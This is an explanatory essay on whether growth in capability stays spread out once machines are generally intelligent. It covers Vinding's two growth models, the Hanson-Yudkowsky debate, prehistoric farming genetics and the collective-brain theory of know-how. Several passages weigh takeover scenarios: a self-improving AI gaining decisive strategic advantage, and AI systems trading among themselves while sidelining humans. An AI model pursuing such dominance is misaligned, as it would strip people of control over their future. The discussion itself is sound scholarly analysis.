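# Does the growth of capability stay distributed once machines are generally intelligent?

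## What the question asks and how it arose

Distributed capability is a society's power to do things that none of its members could do alone. The usual example is the pencil, whose origins Read (1958) traced in *I, Pencil*. The cedar came from Northern California and Oregon, the graphite from Ceylon, the clay mixed with it from Mississippi, and the pumice in the eraser from Italy. Each of these trades depended on others, including the people who made string for the graphite sacks and the harbour pilots who guided the ships. Read concluded that no single person on Earth knew how to make a pencil, not even the president of the pencil company, although American factories made about one and a half billion a year.

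Read, who had founded a free-market institute, meant the story as a lesson against central planning. Apart from the politics, it also shows where the ability to make things lies. Part of that ability is in saws, kilns and ships. Much of the rest is know-how, the practical knowledge of how to make or do something, which is tacit when nobody has written it down or easily could. Capability has mostly grown as many such pieces improved together, and whoever led in one usually faced imitators before getting far ahead.

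The question is whether this pattern of distributed growth will continue once machines have general-purpose intelligence, meaning that they can do most thinking tasks at least as well as skilled people, including tasks their makers never had in mind. The more common term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the philosopher Magnus Vinding defines more strictly in *When Machines Improve Machines* (2020) as a machine that can perform any cognitive task at least as well as any human. If growth stays distributed, no single project, firm or country can pull far ahead of the rest by its own advances. The alternative is local growth, in which one project or system comes to outstrip the rest of the world combined.

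### Two senses of "intelligence"

Vinding separates two things that people in this debate call "intelligence". Cognitive ability is what a single mind can do by thinking alone, roughly what IQ tests try to measure. Capability is the broader ability to achieve a wide range of goals in the world, with whatever tools, materials and organisation that takes. Sotala (2017), in *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, notes that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected 70 definitions of intelligence and found that most of them came down to the broader sense, achieving goals in many environments. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) draws nearly the same distinction as Vinding, using "intelligence" for the individual's cognitive capacity and "techne" for the general ability to solve problems with the help of artefacts.

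Both sides agree that cognitive ability is one input to capability, but they dispute how large an input it is. Sending a spacecraft to the Moon takes clever people, but it also takes alloys, fuel, launch pads and thousands of suppliers. Vinding argues similarly, in a passage that Sotala quotes, that a human alone is hardly more capable than a chimpanzee alone, and that a tribe of thirty humans rules the Earth about as little as thirty chimpanzees do. Humans do have a greater capacity to accumulate information, above all through language. This capacity is modest in one person, but millions of people cooperating with it produced mathematics and computers.

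Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draws the opposite conclusion from the same animal. In a 2008 blog exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, which fills most of Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), he argues that people overlook the brain because it works unnoticed. Writing and scientific method matter, he says, but only because human brains can use them; chimpanzees told to test their ideas by experiment would gain nothing from the advice. Both accounts fit the facts, since a modest difference in brains could be what lets culture accumulate. The remaining dispute is over how much a society that already accumulates culture would gain from better thinking.

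Vadim Kosoy, commenting on Sotala's post, raises a difficulty for Vinding's side. A new machine would start with humanity's accumulated knowledge, unlike a lone human in a forest. Kosoy also thinks that a society's abilities grow much more slowly than its population, because communication is slow and coordination is difficult, so a single machine might surpass a whole society more easily than one would expect from the number of people in it.

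### Two pictures of growth

In 2022 Vinding turned the distinction into two deliberately simple models of economic and technological growth.

In what might be called the thinking model, individual human thinking is by far the main bottleneck, the input that limits the whole even as the others improve. Machines overtake people first at narrow tasks, such as calculating digits of pi around 1950, and later at games and language. For a long time this changes little, because people still do the important tasks. Once machines surpass people at enough of those, the AI systems become the bottleneck, and they keep improving themselves. The economy might then double in months or weeks.

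The network model treats people as one node in a network of tools that includes scientific instruments, mines, engines and computers. People may still be the most important node, but without combustion engines or telecommunications, growth in the world of 1950 would have stopped however intelligent people were. Because the newest tools already help to build the next ones, technology on this view has been improving itself for centuries, gradually and across the whole network. Machines more intelligent than people would ease one bottleneck among many, and growth would continue at roughly its old pace.

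The software engineer Ramez Naam, whom Vinding quotes, points out that Intel uses computers to design faster chips, which make the next round of computers better at chip design. Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger, although people expect such a loop to keep accelerating. One obvious weakness of the example is that human engineers remained in Intel's loop the whole time. Vinding responds with a thought experiment in which a million times as many agents suddenly start working on better software. He argues that chip production and energy would soon limit them and they would be back to the task of advancing the entire economy, so he thinks whether intelligence can explode depends on whether the economy can.

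Vinding treats the models as ends of a spectrum and places himself well towards the network end, partly because world growth rates have drifted down while computers have improved. He considers the reply that a few human skills, such as writing code or planning strategy, may matter enormously for growth while most matter little. Under the thinking model, we would then expect a long quiet spell followed by a sudden jump. Vinding answers that hardware would still be an obstacle. The strength of that answer depends on how much of the hardware problem can be solved by thinking and how much depends on machines, materials and time.

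### Speed and spread

How fast capability grows is a separate question from how widely people or projects share in it, so the choice between the thinking model and the network model is not simply a choice for or against a single runaway machine. Extrapolating from earlier jumps in growth, Hanson suggested that the world economy might come to double about once a month, compared with about every 23 years at 3 percent annual growth, but he does not expect any one team to own the result. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) reprints Hanson's account of the scenario he rejects, in which a small team with tiny resources finds a big innovation in AI design, and within days or months its system becomes better at innovating or stealing than everyone else put together. Hanson likens this to a comic-book plot with a super-villain. The engineer Eric Drexler, who expects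 AI to arrive as a broad array of specialised services, also combines rapid growth with many participants.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that his argument would still hold if the intelligence explosion took two years, rather than the week that people remember. A 2-gigahertz processor performs about 10<sup>15</sup> sequential steps in a week and about 10<sup>19</sup> in a century, and he regarded that whole range as a narrow window. Hanson answered that if the machine became visible after the first year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that this would still be a local takeoff, and that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

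Faster growth can make capability less evenly distributed because it increases the advantage of a head start. In an economy growing at 3 percent a year, a three-month lead amounts to less than 1 percent more output. If output doubles every month, the same lead amounts to eight times the output. Rivals who copy quickly enough to keep up in the slow economy may fall too far behind to catch up in the fast one, unless copying speeds up as well.

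Fewer people have argued that gradual growth could end in one-sided dominance, but it is possible in theory. Tobias Sytsma of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, models two competing economic blocs in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026). In his model, the leader's income can pay for more hardware, which allows wider use of AI, which in turn improves the AI, until the follower can no longer challenge the lead. This gradual route accounted for about 4 percent of the simulation runs that reached a hundredfold income gap.

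| | Growth stays distributed | Growth becomes local |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual** | Many tools and industries improve together at roughly the present pace. Expected by Magnus Vinding. | A lead compounds through income, hardware and use, without a self-improvement explosion. A possibility in Sytsma's model. |
| **Fast** | A large economy of AI systems grows very quickly, with no single winner. Expected by Robin Hanson and Eric Drexler. | One self-improving system overtakes everyone else. Expected by Eliezer Yudkowsky and, as a serious possibility, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. |

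Growth could stay distributed, with no single machine dominating, and still leave humans with almost no share of it. J Storrs Hall, whose argument Sotala discusses, pictured a community of AIs in which each does best by specialising and trading. In his scenario it grows from 30,000 human equivalents to about 5 billion in a decade, doubling roughly every seven months. To a mind running a thousand times faster than a human one, a job that takes a fellow machine what feels like an hour would seem to take a human a month and a half, so the machines would soon prefer to hire each other for purely mental work. Sotala concludes that such a community might trade with humans at first and later take off collectively, with little further use for them.

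### From Good to Vinding

The idea of runaway technical progress is older than the computer. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction. Adams later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In the mid-twentieth century, the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of an approaching "singularity" in human history.

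The British mathematician Irving John Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind in an "intelligence explosion". Good called it "the last invention that man need ever make". His argument moves from thinking to building in one step, but that step involves everything in Vinding's network other than thinking. The argument concerns speed and leaves open whether one machine or thousands would take part.

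The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that rivalry would drive the development of superintelligent machines, because people had so much to gain that they would stop at nothing to build them first. The spread of capability became a subject of its own in 2008, when Hanson imagined a company called UberTool. It makes tools that improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge suddenly with costs low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out to build tools that help build better tools, and developed the computer mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually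 accumulate from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to count. He compared a saver who spends the interest each year, so that wealth *y* rises by a constant amount, d*y*/d*t* = *A*, with one who reinvests it, so that d*y*/d*t* = *Ay* and wealth grows exponentially as *e<sup>At</sup>*. In his view, human science resembles the first saver in one respect, because the brain that makes discoveries stays the same even as they lead to further discoveries. An AI that could redesign itself would be like the second saver, because it would improve the mind that makes the discoveries. Hanson objected that being able to change one's own design does not mean knowing how to improve it.

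Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than their tone suggests. Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the others. Lumpiness widens the gap, because results vary more when they depend on a few large steps than on many small ones. Leaked information, shared standards and competitors' need for one another's inputs narrow it. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added other factors, including how quickly a competitor can use its output as a resource for its next round of work. He gave the most weight to that factor and to how earlier wins help a competitor win again, and he thought these two explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not.

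Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011. According to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, the motion was that first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions had. Yudkowsky spoke for it and Hanson against. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) named the feared outcome decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Vinding's *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016) argued that capability lies in the whole network of people and tools, and he condensed that case into two models in 2022. Fisher and Severini argue that such disputes are fundamentally philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, and less about the machines themselves. Vinding's models fit that description, since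 they nearly agree about the world of 20,000 BC but have begun to diverge by 1500, long before computers existed.

### How close the condition is

By December 2026 the leading AI systems do a large part of the thinking work that can be done on a computer. They write software, prove new mathematical theorems, and work for hours without help on tasks that would take a skilled person a day, and one general model can do all of these. They still make confident mistakes, and people still steer most long projects. A language model also can't mine graphite or repair a kiln by itself. The economist Noah Smith writes on his blog Noahpinion that "not much has changed since we entered the intelligence explosion": most people use AI every day and companies are building data centres quickly, but employment has seen no significant disruption and productivity growth is solid but not remarkable. This is only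 weak evidence against a future explosion, because the thinking model allows for a period of little change until machines have taken over enough of the remaining tasks.

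## Who gained from earlier jumps in growth

World economic growth has sped up several times, and each time some group sped up first. How much those groups gained is the main historical evidence on whether a jump in growth tends to produce a single winner. Robin Hanson concluded that first movers have gained less with each jump. Some of his numbers have since turned out to be wrong, and his conclusion depends on what counts as a gain.

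### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, tried to describe two million years of economic history with a few steady growth rates. His data were 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce. Most came from the economist Brad De Long, who had estimated world product from population. Until a century or two ago nearly everyone lived close to subsistence, so population is a fair guide to total output. The early part of the series is therefore really a population estimate, and such estimates are rough.

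A hyperbola, a curve on which growth keeps accelerating, fitted these data badly. It missed by 10 percent on average and reached infinity in 2004. Hanson got the error down to 1.7 percent with three exponential modes, periods in which the economy doubles at a constant interval, although a model with more adjustable numbers will usually fit better. He joined each old mode to the new one with the formula

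*C* = (*x<sup>a</sup>* + *y<sup>a</sup>*)<sup>1/*a*</sup>

where *x* and *y* are the sizes of the old and new economies and *a* sets how sharply one gives way to the other. With *a* = 1 the two simply add up. A large *a* gives a sudden switch and a small one gives a slow blend. Farming came out at 2.4, which makes sense if farmers and hunters competed for the same land. Industry came out at 0.094, a very slow blend, perhaps because better farming freed workers for factories and better machines went back to the farms.

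Each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If the next jump is of similar size, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The same method is much worse at predicting dates. Had the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996. The model also predicts that the industrial mode would overtake the older one in 2020, when total growth would be the average of the two rates, between 5 and 6 percent a year. Actual growth has stayed nearer 3 percent.

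Ten years later, Hanson asked who had gained from each transition in *History of Transition Inequality*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. When many-celled organisms appeared, one probably tiny lineage soon came to dominate the metabolism of life on Earth. The first humans did almost as well. Everyone alive seems to descend from groups that at times numbered a few thousand at most, and later waves of migrants out of Africa almost completely displaced earlier ones. Farmers did less well. In Europe, Africa and Bali, he wrote, invading farmers supplied about 20 to 50 percent of the later population, and the rest descended from locals who had learned to farm in time. Industry seemed to bring the smallest advantage. Western Europe had about 18 percent of the world's people in 1500 and has about 4 percent today.

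The next day, in *Outside View of Singularity* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggested why the gains might have shrunk. Each doubling of the economy now takes fewer generations, so a lead that lasts a given number of doublings gives one family line less time to outbreed another. People have also become better at sharing information, so an insight can spread without its holders displacing anyone. And regions now depend on one another more. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained much more on outsiders.

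| Growth mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | 25-year generations per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains (size only) | 550 million years ago | 34 million years | not comparable |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | about 9,000 |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | about 36 |
| Industry | 2020, in Hanson's fit | 6.3 years (about 15 in practice) | less than one |

Hanson trusted the arguments from information and interdependence more than the argument from generations. That argument depends on how quickly the next kind of worker reproduces, and a program can be copied in minutes. He expected only moderate inequality next time, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

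### Farmers and foragers

The farming figure is out of date. Early studies of mitochondrial DNA, which passes only from mother to child, suggested that much of Europeans' ancestry came from local hunter-gatherers. Geneticists have since sequenced DNA from ancient skeletons. Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*, put the change in ancestry at 70 to 100 percent across most of Europe between 6500 and 4000 BC, as people descended from farmers in what is now western Turkey moved in.

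LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, estimated how much of farming's spread came from foragers learning to farm. They simulated individuals who moved, aged, had children and competed for food on a map of Europe, and gave each forager a chance of taking up farming that rose with the share of farmers nearby. Then they adjusted that chance until the simulated ancestry matched that of 618 skeletons, in which farmer ancestry falls off slowly with distance from Turkey. In the best match, about one farmer in a thousand converted a forager each year at the edge of the advance, and learning made farming spread about half a percent faster than migration alone would have. The estimate is an upper limit, because it attributes all surviving forager ancestry to learning and none to intermarriage.

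Their simulations are also a reason to be careful with figures like Hanson's. With a learning rate 5 to 100 times higher, farmers' migration would still have driven most of the advance, but farmer ancestry would not have spread across the continent. So a population that kept most of its local ancestry could have got farming mainly from migrants.

In Europe, foragers' descendants did get a share in the farming world, but it was small and often came late. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* (Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues, 2025) estimates that farmer populations in central Europe were about five times as large as forager ones. Mixing between the two rose after the farmers arrived, probably over many centuries, though the length of that period is very uncertain. In Iberia too, hunter-gatherer ancestry rose after the first mixing, from about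 9 to 20 percent, according to *The spatiotemporal patterns of major human admixture events during the European Holocene*.

In the parts of Africa studied, the share of ancestry that came from local people after farming or herding arrived ranged from almost none to most of it. Tallman, Sungo and colleagues (2023), in *Whole genomes from Angola and Mozambique inform about the origins and dispersals*, studied 350 people from Angola and Mozambique, where Bantu-speaking peoples had arrived in an expansion that probably owed much to agriculture. They traced 99 percent of the ancestry of their Angolan sample, and 97 percent of the Mozambican one, to Bantu speakers. Mixing was more extensive further south, in Namibia, Botswana and South Africa. Lipson, Ringbauer and colleagues (2025), in *High continuity of forager ancestry in the Neolithic of the eastern Maghreb*, studied the coast of what is now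 Tunisia and Algeria. They found that people at one site kept about 76 to 92 percent local ancestry while they took up sheep, goats and some cattle. These people still ate land snails and left no sign of domesticated crops. In Morocco, migrants from Europe seem to have introduced farming, which local groups then adopted quickly, as *Northwest African Neolithic initiated by migrants from Iberia and Levant* describes.

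The wetlands of the lower Rhine and Meuse are the main European exception. A population with about half hunter-gatherer ancestry lasted there some three thousand years longer than in most of the continent. All 43 men whom Olalde and colleagues tested from the early and middle part of this period carried male-line ancestry common among hunter-gatherers, while most of the maternal lines came from farmers. This suggests that farming women joined forager communities and may have brought farming techniques with them. The land also suited fishing and hunting better than the early farmers' crops, so local people could adopt as much of farming as they found useful.

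The large lead that early farmers gained did not always protect them from later groups with an advantage. In Denmark, farmers abruptly replaced the hunter-gatherers, but about a thousand years later herders with ancestry from the eastern steppe replaced the farmers, according to *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark*. In Britain, newcomers from the continent, mostly from the lower Rhine and Meuse, replaced 90 to 100 percent of the earlier farmers' ancestry.

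### Descendants, output and conquest

Hanson's industrial figures count people, which misses most of what Europe gained. His starting figure of 18 percent also looks high, since the economic historian Angus Maddison put Western Europe at about 13 percent of the world's population in 1500 and about 18 percent of its output. The later figure of 4 percent counts only people living in the region, not the descendants of those who settled in the Americas and Australia. Hanson treated those descendants separately. He thought it unlikely that more than half of people today descend from the Western Europeans of 1500, and he put their gain at less than a factor of 2.5. Starting from Maddison's 13 percent, the same limit of one half would allow a factor of nearly four.

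Hanson noted that the gain in GDP was larger but gave no figures. Maddison estimated that Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together produced about 18 percent of world output in 1500, 25 percent in 1820 and 54 percent in 1913. China's share fell from about a third in 1820 to under a tenth in 1913.

The gap in political control was even wider. By a common estimate, Europeans had conquered 84 percent of the world's land at some point by 1914. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and modern rifles killed about 10,000 opponents in a morning and lost about fifty of its own men. One reader of Overcoming Bias objected to Hanson's post on these grounds, saying the relevant inequality was in power, not genes. Most people in colonial Asia and Africa survived, and their numbers later grew fast, so a count of descendants can make a century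 of domination look like a modest lead. In the Americas and Australia, where disease did much of the killing, even a count of descendants shows heavy losses.

Many rival states shared in the gains from industrialisation, and Britain, which industrialised first, did not keep its lead. It produced about 5 percent of world output in 1820, 9 percent in 1870 and 3 percent by the early 2000s. It never came close to outstripping the rest of the world combined, as local growth would require. Industrial growth was distributed among the countries that industrialised, but it was very unequal between them and everyone else.

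### How a lead leaks away

Britain tried to keep its advantage by barring skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of textile machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs and left for America in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island. Trade also spread the technology, because a buyer can take a machine apart and copy it.

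Knowledge also travelled in print. Hanson noticed that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product still took about a century to double. He suggested, with little confidence, that the industrial mode might fundamentally be a new way of spreading knowledge. Specialists wrote to other specialists wherever they lived, whereas seeds and tools had spread between neighbours.

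Technologies spread slowly between countries. In a 2010 paper, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention, though newer technologies arrived faster. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they first adopted a technology but falling further behind in how much they used it. A country may get its first telephones early and still have very few of them decades later, so dates of first adoption make the spread of capability look more even than it has been.

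Secrecy did not delay the Soviet atomic bomb much. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The American government published a general account of the project in August 1945. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, passed the plutonium design to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build a reactor and a plutonium plant, which took up much of the four years.

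The United States did not turn its nuclear monopoly into lasting dominance. One reason is that a bomb, even if it counts as a single large advance, does not speed up the design of the next one, so the lead did not compound. The Americans also could not hide that a bomb was possible, which was useful for rivals to know. Software may be easier to hide. A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias argued that farms and factories are easy to reverse-engineer, while code that never leaves its owner's server is extremely hard to copy. Such code could still be stolen, as secrets were from Los Alamos.

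### Chimpanzees and Australians

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks why the country that knows the most does not pull further and further ahead, as it should if knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get. His answer is that improvements in one country soon spread to others. At the time, China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia's by about 3 percent, and Yudkowsky attributed the difference to how easily China could import knowledge that others had already produced.

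When a mutation improved the brains of human ancestors, chimpanzees did not get it, because practically no genes passed between the two species afterwards. Better brains may also have increased the pressure for still better ones, but Yudkowsky argues that this feedback would not have put humans far ahead if the improvements had been spreading to other primates, the way viruses very occasionally carry a gene from one species to another.

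This is close to Hanson's point that insight-holders displace others when they cannot share what they know. He and Yudkowsky mostly disagree about which case AI will resemble. In the LessWrong discussion *How is this not a surface analogy?*, a commenter asked Yudkowsky why one AI's innovations would not soon spread to the others in a society like ours.

Yudkowsky answered with two extreme cases. In one, AI systems differ so much in design that an improvement to one is useless to another, and the few leading projects publish little. A rival only seven days behind could then face a large technological gap. In the other, designs converge and AIs sell improvements to one another, so a laggard grows faster by buying what others have discovered. He leaned towards the first case, mainly because he expected the returns on self-improvement to be large enough to outweigh everything else. As an illustration,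 he imagined a trick that yields superintelligence five seconds after its discovery. He did not find such a trick plausible, but if it existed, the runner-up would be very unlikely to discover it within the same five seconds.

People could end up in the chimpanzees' position even if machines share everything with each other. One program might load a better method of thinking from another, but nobody can load it into a human brain. Yudkowsky compares humans in this situation to a country that can stay poor indefinitely because its laws keep out foreign capital.

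The ancient DNA complicates his contrast. European foragers and farmers belonged to one species and in many places coexisted for generations. They could trade, talk and marry, and sometimes did. Yet LaPolice and colleagues estimate that very few foragers learned to farm from their neighbours. The herders of the eastern Maghreb did adopt at least part of the new economy. Whether an advantage spreads therefore depends on more than whether copying is physically possible, and these two cases suggest that land, custom and the usefulness of the new technique all matter.

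### What so few cases can predict

Hanson's trend has four points, and the people left behind could have copied the leaders only in the farming and industrial transitions. Correcting his farming figure does not change the order. First movers took nearly everything in the human transition, 70 to 100 percent in most of Europe with farming, and probably less than half with industry. But nearly all of the fall now comes between farming and industry, and that fall looks much smaller if measured by output or conquered land instead of descendants.

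Yudkowsky also objects to the method of predicting from the record of similar cases and ignoring the details of the one at hand, which psychologists call the outside view. It beats detailed forecasts of things like when people will finish their Christmas shopping, but this year's shopping is very like last year's, and the arrival of AI is much less like the arrival of farming. People who take the outside view also choose different records. Hanson chose economic transitions, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil chose Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. Someone in an online discussion chose prophecies of a new world, none of which has come true. Yudkowsky doesn't know how to settle a disagreement over which record to use, whereas people can at least test rival accounts of causes against evidence.

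He also borrows an argument from the economist Robert Lucas. In the 1970s, governments relied on an observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment, which shifted once they changed policy to exploit it. Growth rates observed while only humans did research could shift in the same way once machines do it.

Hanson's defence is that stories about causes are easy to invent and hard to check, and that people always find reasons why their own case is the exception. This is a fair warning about detailed takeover scenarios, but four cases are still too few for good statistics. *A note on historical economic growth*, from the blog Cold Takes, finds no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a pattern, but accepts Hanson's extrapolation of growth rates as a best guess if they do. *Historical economic growth trends*, from the research group AI Impacts, leaves open how much weight past trends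 deserve.

Hanson's argument from generations assumes that the length of a lead, measured in doublings of the economy, stays about the same, and the historical record offers a little evidence on this. Farming crossed roughly 3,000 kilometres of Europe at about one kilometre a year, so the far side was some 3,000 years behind, or a little over three doublings of the farming economy. The average lag of 45 years for modern technologies is three doublings at the recent pace of 15 years, but slightly less than one at the 58-year pace that one of Hanson's fits gives for 1730 to 1903. If the next economy doubled every two weeks and the ratio held, rivals would trail by roughly two to seven weeks and the leader would be two to ten times ahead. These are only two rough cases, however, and some lags may not shrink with the doubling time, especially where followers have to dig mines or build plants.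 The Soviet Union needed four years to match the American bomb, which would be about a hundred doublings at the two-week pace.

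## Know-how held by many people, and whether machines can copy it

Samuel Slater brought cotton spinning to America in his memory, though he still needed Rhode Island craftsmen to build the machines. Most know-how is harder to transfer, because people have to learn it from one another and usually get it slightly wrong. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and several colleagues argue that these errors explain why complex skills have depended on large, connected populations, an idea often called the collective brain. The simple mathematics behind this idea also helps in working out what would change if machines could copy know-how without error.

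### Why a skill needs many learners

Suppose everyone who makes fishing nets on an island learned by watching the best net-maker they could find. Most end up making worse nets than their teacher, because they misremember a knot or never notice how the teacher chose the fibre. A few make better nets, through a lucky mistake or an experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. Nets improve over time if the best net-maker in each generation tends to be better than the best in the one before, which is more likely in a larger group.

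Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, expressed the change in average skill from one generation to the next as

Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here *N* is the number of people who learn from one another. *α* measures how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and *β* measures how much copies vary. A skill that is hard to imitate but at which everyone makes the same mistakes has a large *α* and a small *β*.

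The formula follows from assuming that each learner's skill is a random draw from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The curve's peak lies *α* below the teacher's skill, and the tail puts the average 0.577*β* above the peak, so the average learner falls short of the teacher by *α* − 0.577*β*. But the teacher was the best of *N* people, and the best of *N* such draws exceeds their average by *β* ln *N*. The formula is this gain minus the shortfall.

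If *α* is seven times *β*, a group of 4,000 learners gains 1.87*β* per generation, and a group of 300 loses 0.72*β*. A group breaks even when ln *N* = 7 − 0.577, which is about 616 people. If *α* is eight times *β*, the break-even size is about 1,670, because each increase of one in the ratio multiplies that size by about 2.7. A shrinking population should therefore lose its hardest skills first, and it may keep improving the easy ones.

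Two features of the formula matter later for machines. Scatter helps, because without it no learner would surpass the teacher. The benefit of group size grows only with its logarithm, so doubling the group adds the same 0.69*β* whether it has a hundred members or a million.

### What happened in Tasmania

Henrich developed the model to explain Tasmania's small toolkit. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal peoples across the strait, 200 kilometres away, had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, several kinds of net and sewn bark canoes.

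Some of the difference seems to come from losses. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers from 7,000 years ago, and one for every fifteen in layers from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappear from the record. Fish bones had disappeared from sites all over the island by about 3,800 years ago, and early European visitors wrote that Tasmanians were disgusted by the idea of eating fish. Stone tools, however, became smaller and finer. The formula predicts this mixture of losses and improvements for a group that has shrunk.

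Henrich estimated that the 4,000 Tasmanians alive at European contact included about 800 learners for any one craft, after leaving out children, older people and whichever sex did not practise it. That is enough people to sustain a skill with an *α*/*β* ratio of seven, but too few for a ratio of eight. He had no measurements of *α* or *β* for any real tool, so the calculation shows only that isolation could have caused the losses.

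The main rival explanation is that Tasmanians gave up tools that were no longer worth making in their climate. Henrich responded by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, which lies ten degrees further south and has similar cold winds and vegetation. People there also hunted seals and gathered shellfish, and their population was at least twice as large. They fished with nets and barbed spears, sewed capes and leggings, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. If a cold coast made such things useless in Tasmania, it should have made them useless in Tierra del Fuego too.

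Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) dispute the record in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They argue that the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making is the bone point, which was easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Later Tasmanians wove baskets, built seaworthy canoes and waterproof shelters, mined ochre, and passed on long songs and creation stories, all of which seem harder to learn. If so, they didn't lose the hardest skills first. It is also uncertain whether Tasmanians ever fished, since another archaeologist has suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich had already argued that a coastal people who never took up fishing would be just as puzzling as one who gave it up.

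Vaesen and colleagues also object that real learners do not all seek out the best expert. In many small societies, children learn mostly from a parent or other relatives. Simulations show no link between population size and skill if learners copy only the parent of the same sex, or copy whatever is most common. Henrich had considered a milder case, in which learners copy the best person part of the time and a parent otherwise. This slows the change in skill but leaves the break-even population size the same, so the objection is strongest where people almost never learn from outstanding strangers. Krist Vaesen's earlier paper, *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), was more favorable to Henrich's model. It concluded that the model largely survived tests with more cautious assumptions, while a later model by the archaeologist Adam Powell and colleagues did not.

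### Islands, students and paper planes

Islands are a better place to test the theory than continents, because researchers can count the people on them and estimate how much contact they had with other groups. In 2010, the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd did this for ten Pacific societies as they were around the time of early European contact. They counted each society's tools for fishing and gathering shellfish, and scored each tool's complexity by its number of parts. The science writer Matt Ridley gives two examples from the study: a stick for prying clams off a reef, which scored 1, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever, which scored 16.

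Larger populations tended to have more kinds of tool, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii had 250 times as many people but only five to six times as many kinds of tool, which is about what one would expect if the number of kinds grows with the logarithm of population. There was also a lot of scatter. The Trobriand Islands, with about 8,000 people, had 19 kinds of tool, fewer than half as many as Yap, which had about 4,800 people. With only ten societies in the sample, a few unusual islands can change the result a lot.

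Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies, including this one, that compared population size with at least one other explanation. Only two found the predicted effect, this one and *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, a study led by Mark Collard, one of the critics. In the 40 farming and herding societies Collard's study covered, population size accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of tools used to get food and 39 percent of the variation in their total number of parts. The other six studies found no effect, and in four of them the risk of food running out was the only factor associated with complicated tools.

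Defenders of the theory think many of these tests were unfair. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, accused the critics of misunderstanding the work and ignoring much of the evidence. Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, argue that the size of a single band is the wrong measure, because the theory is about the number of people who share information, and neighbouring bands on a continent may trade and marry across hundreds of kilometres. They add that several of the negative studies used the same datasets, and that nobody claimed that numbers alone decide how many tools people make. Danger and scarcity may create the need for a complicated toolkit, while the number of learners limits whether people can sustain one. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute with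 existing data.

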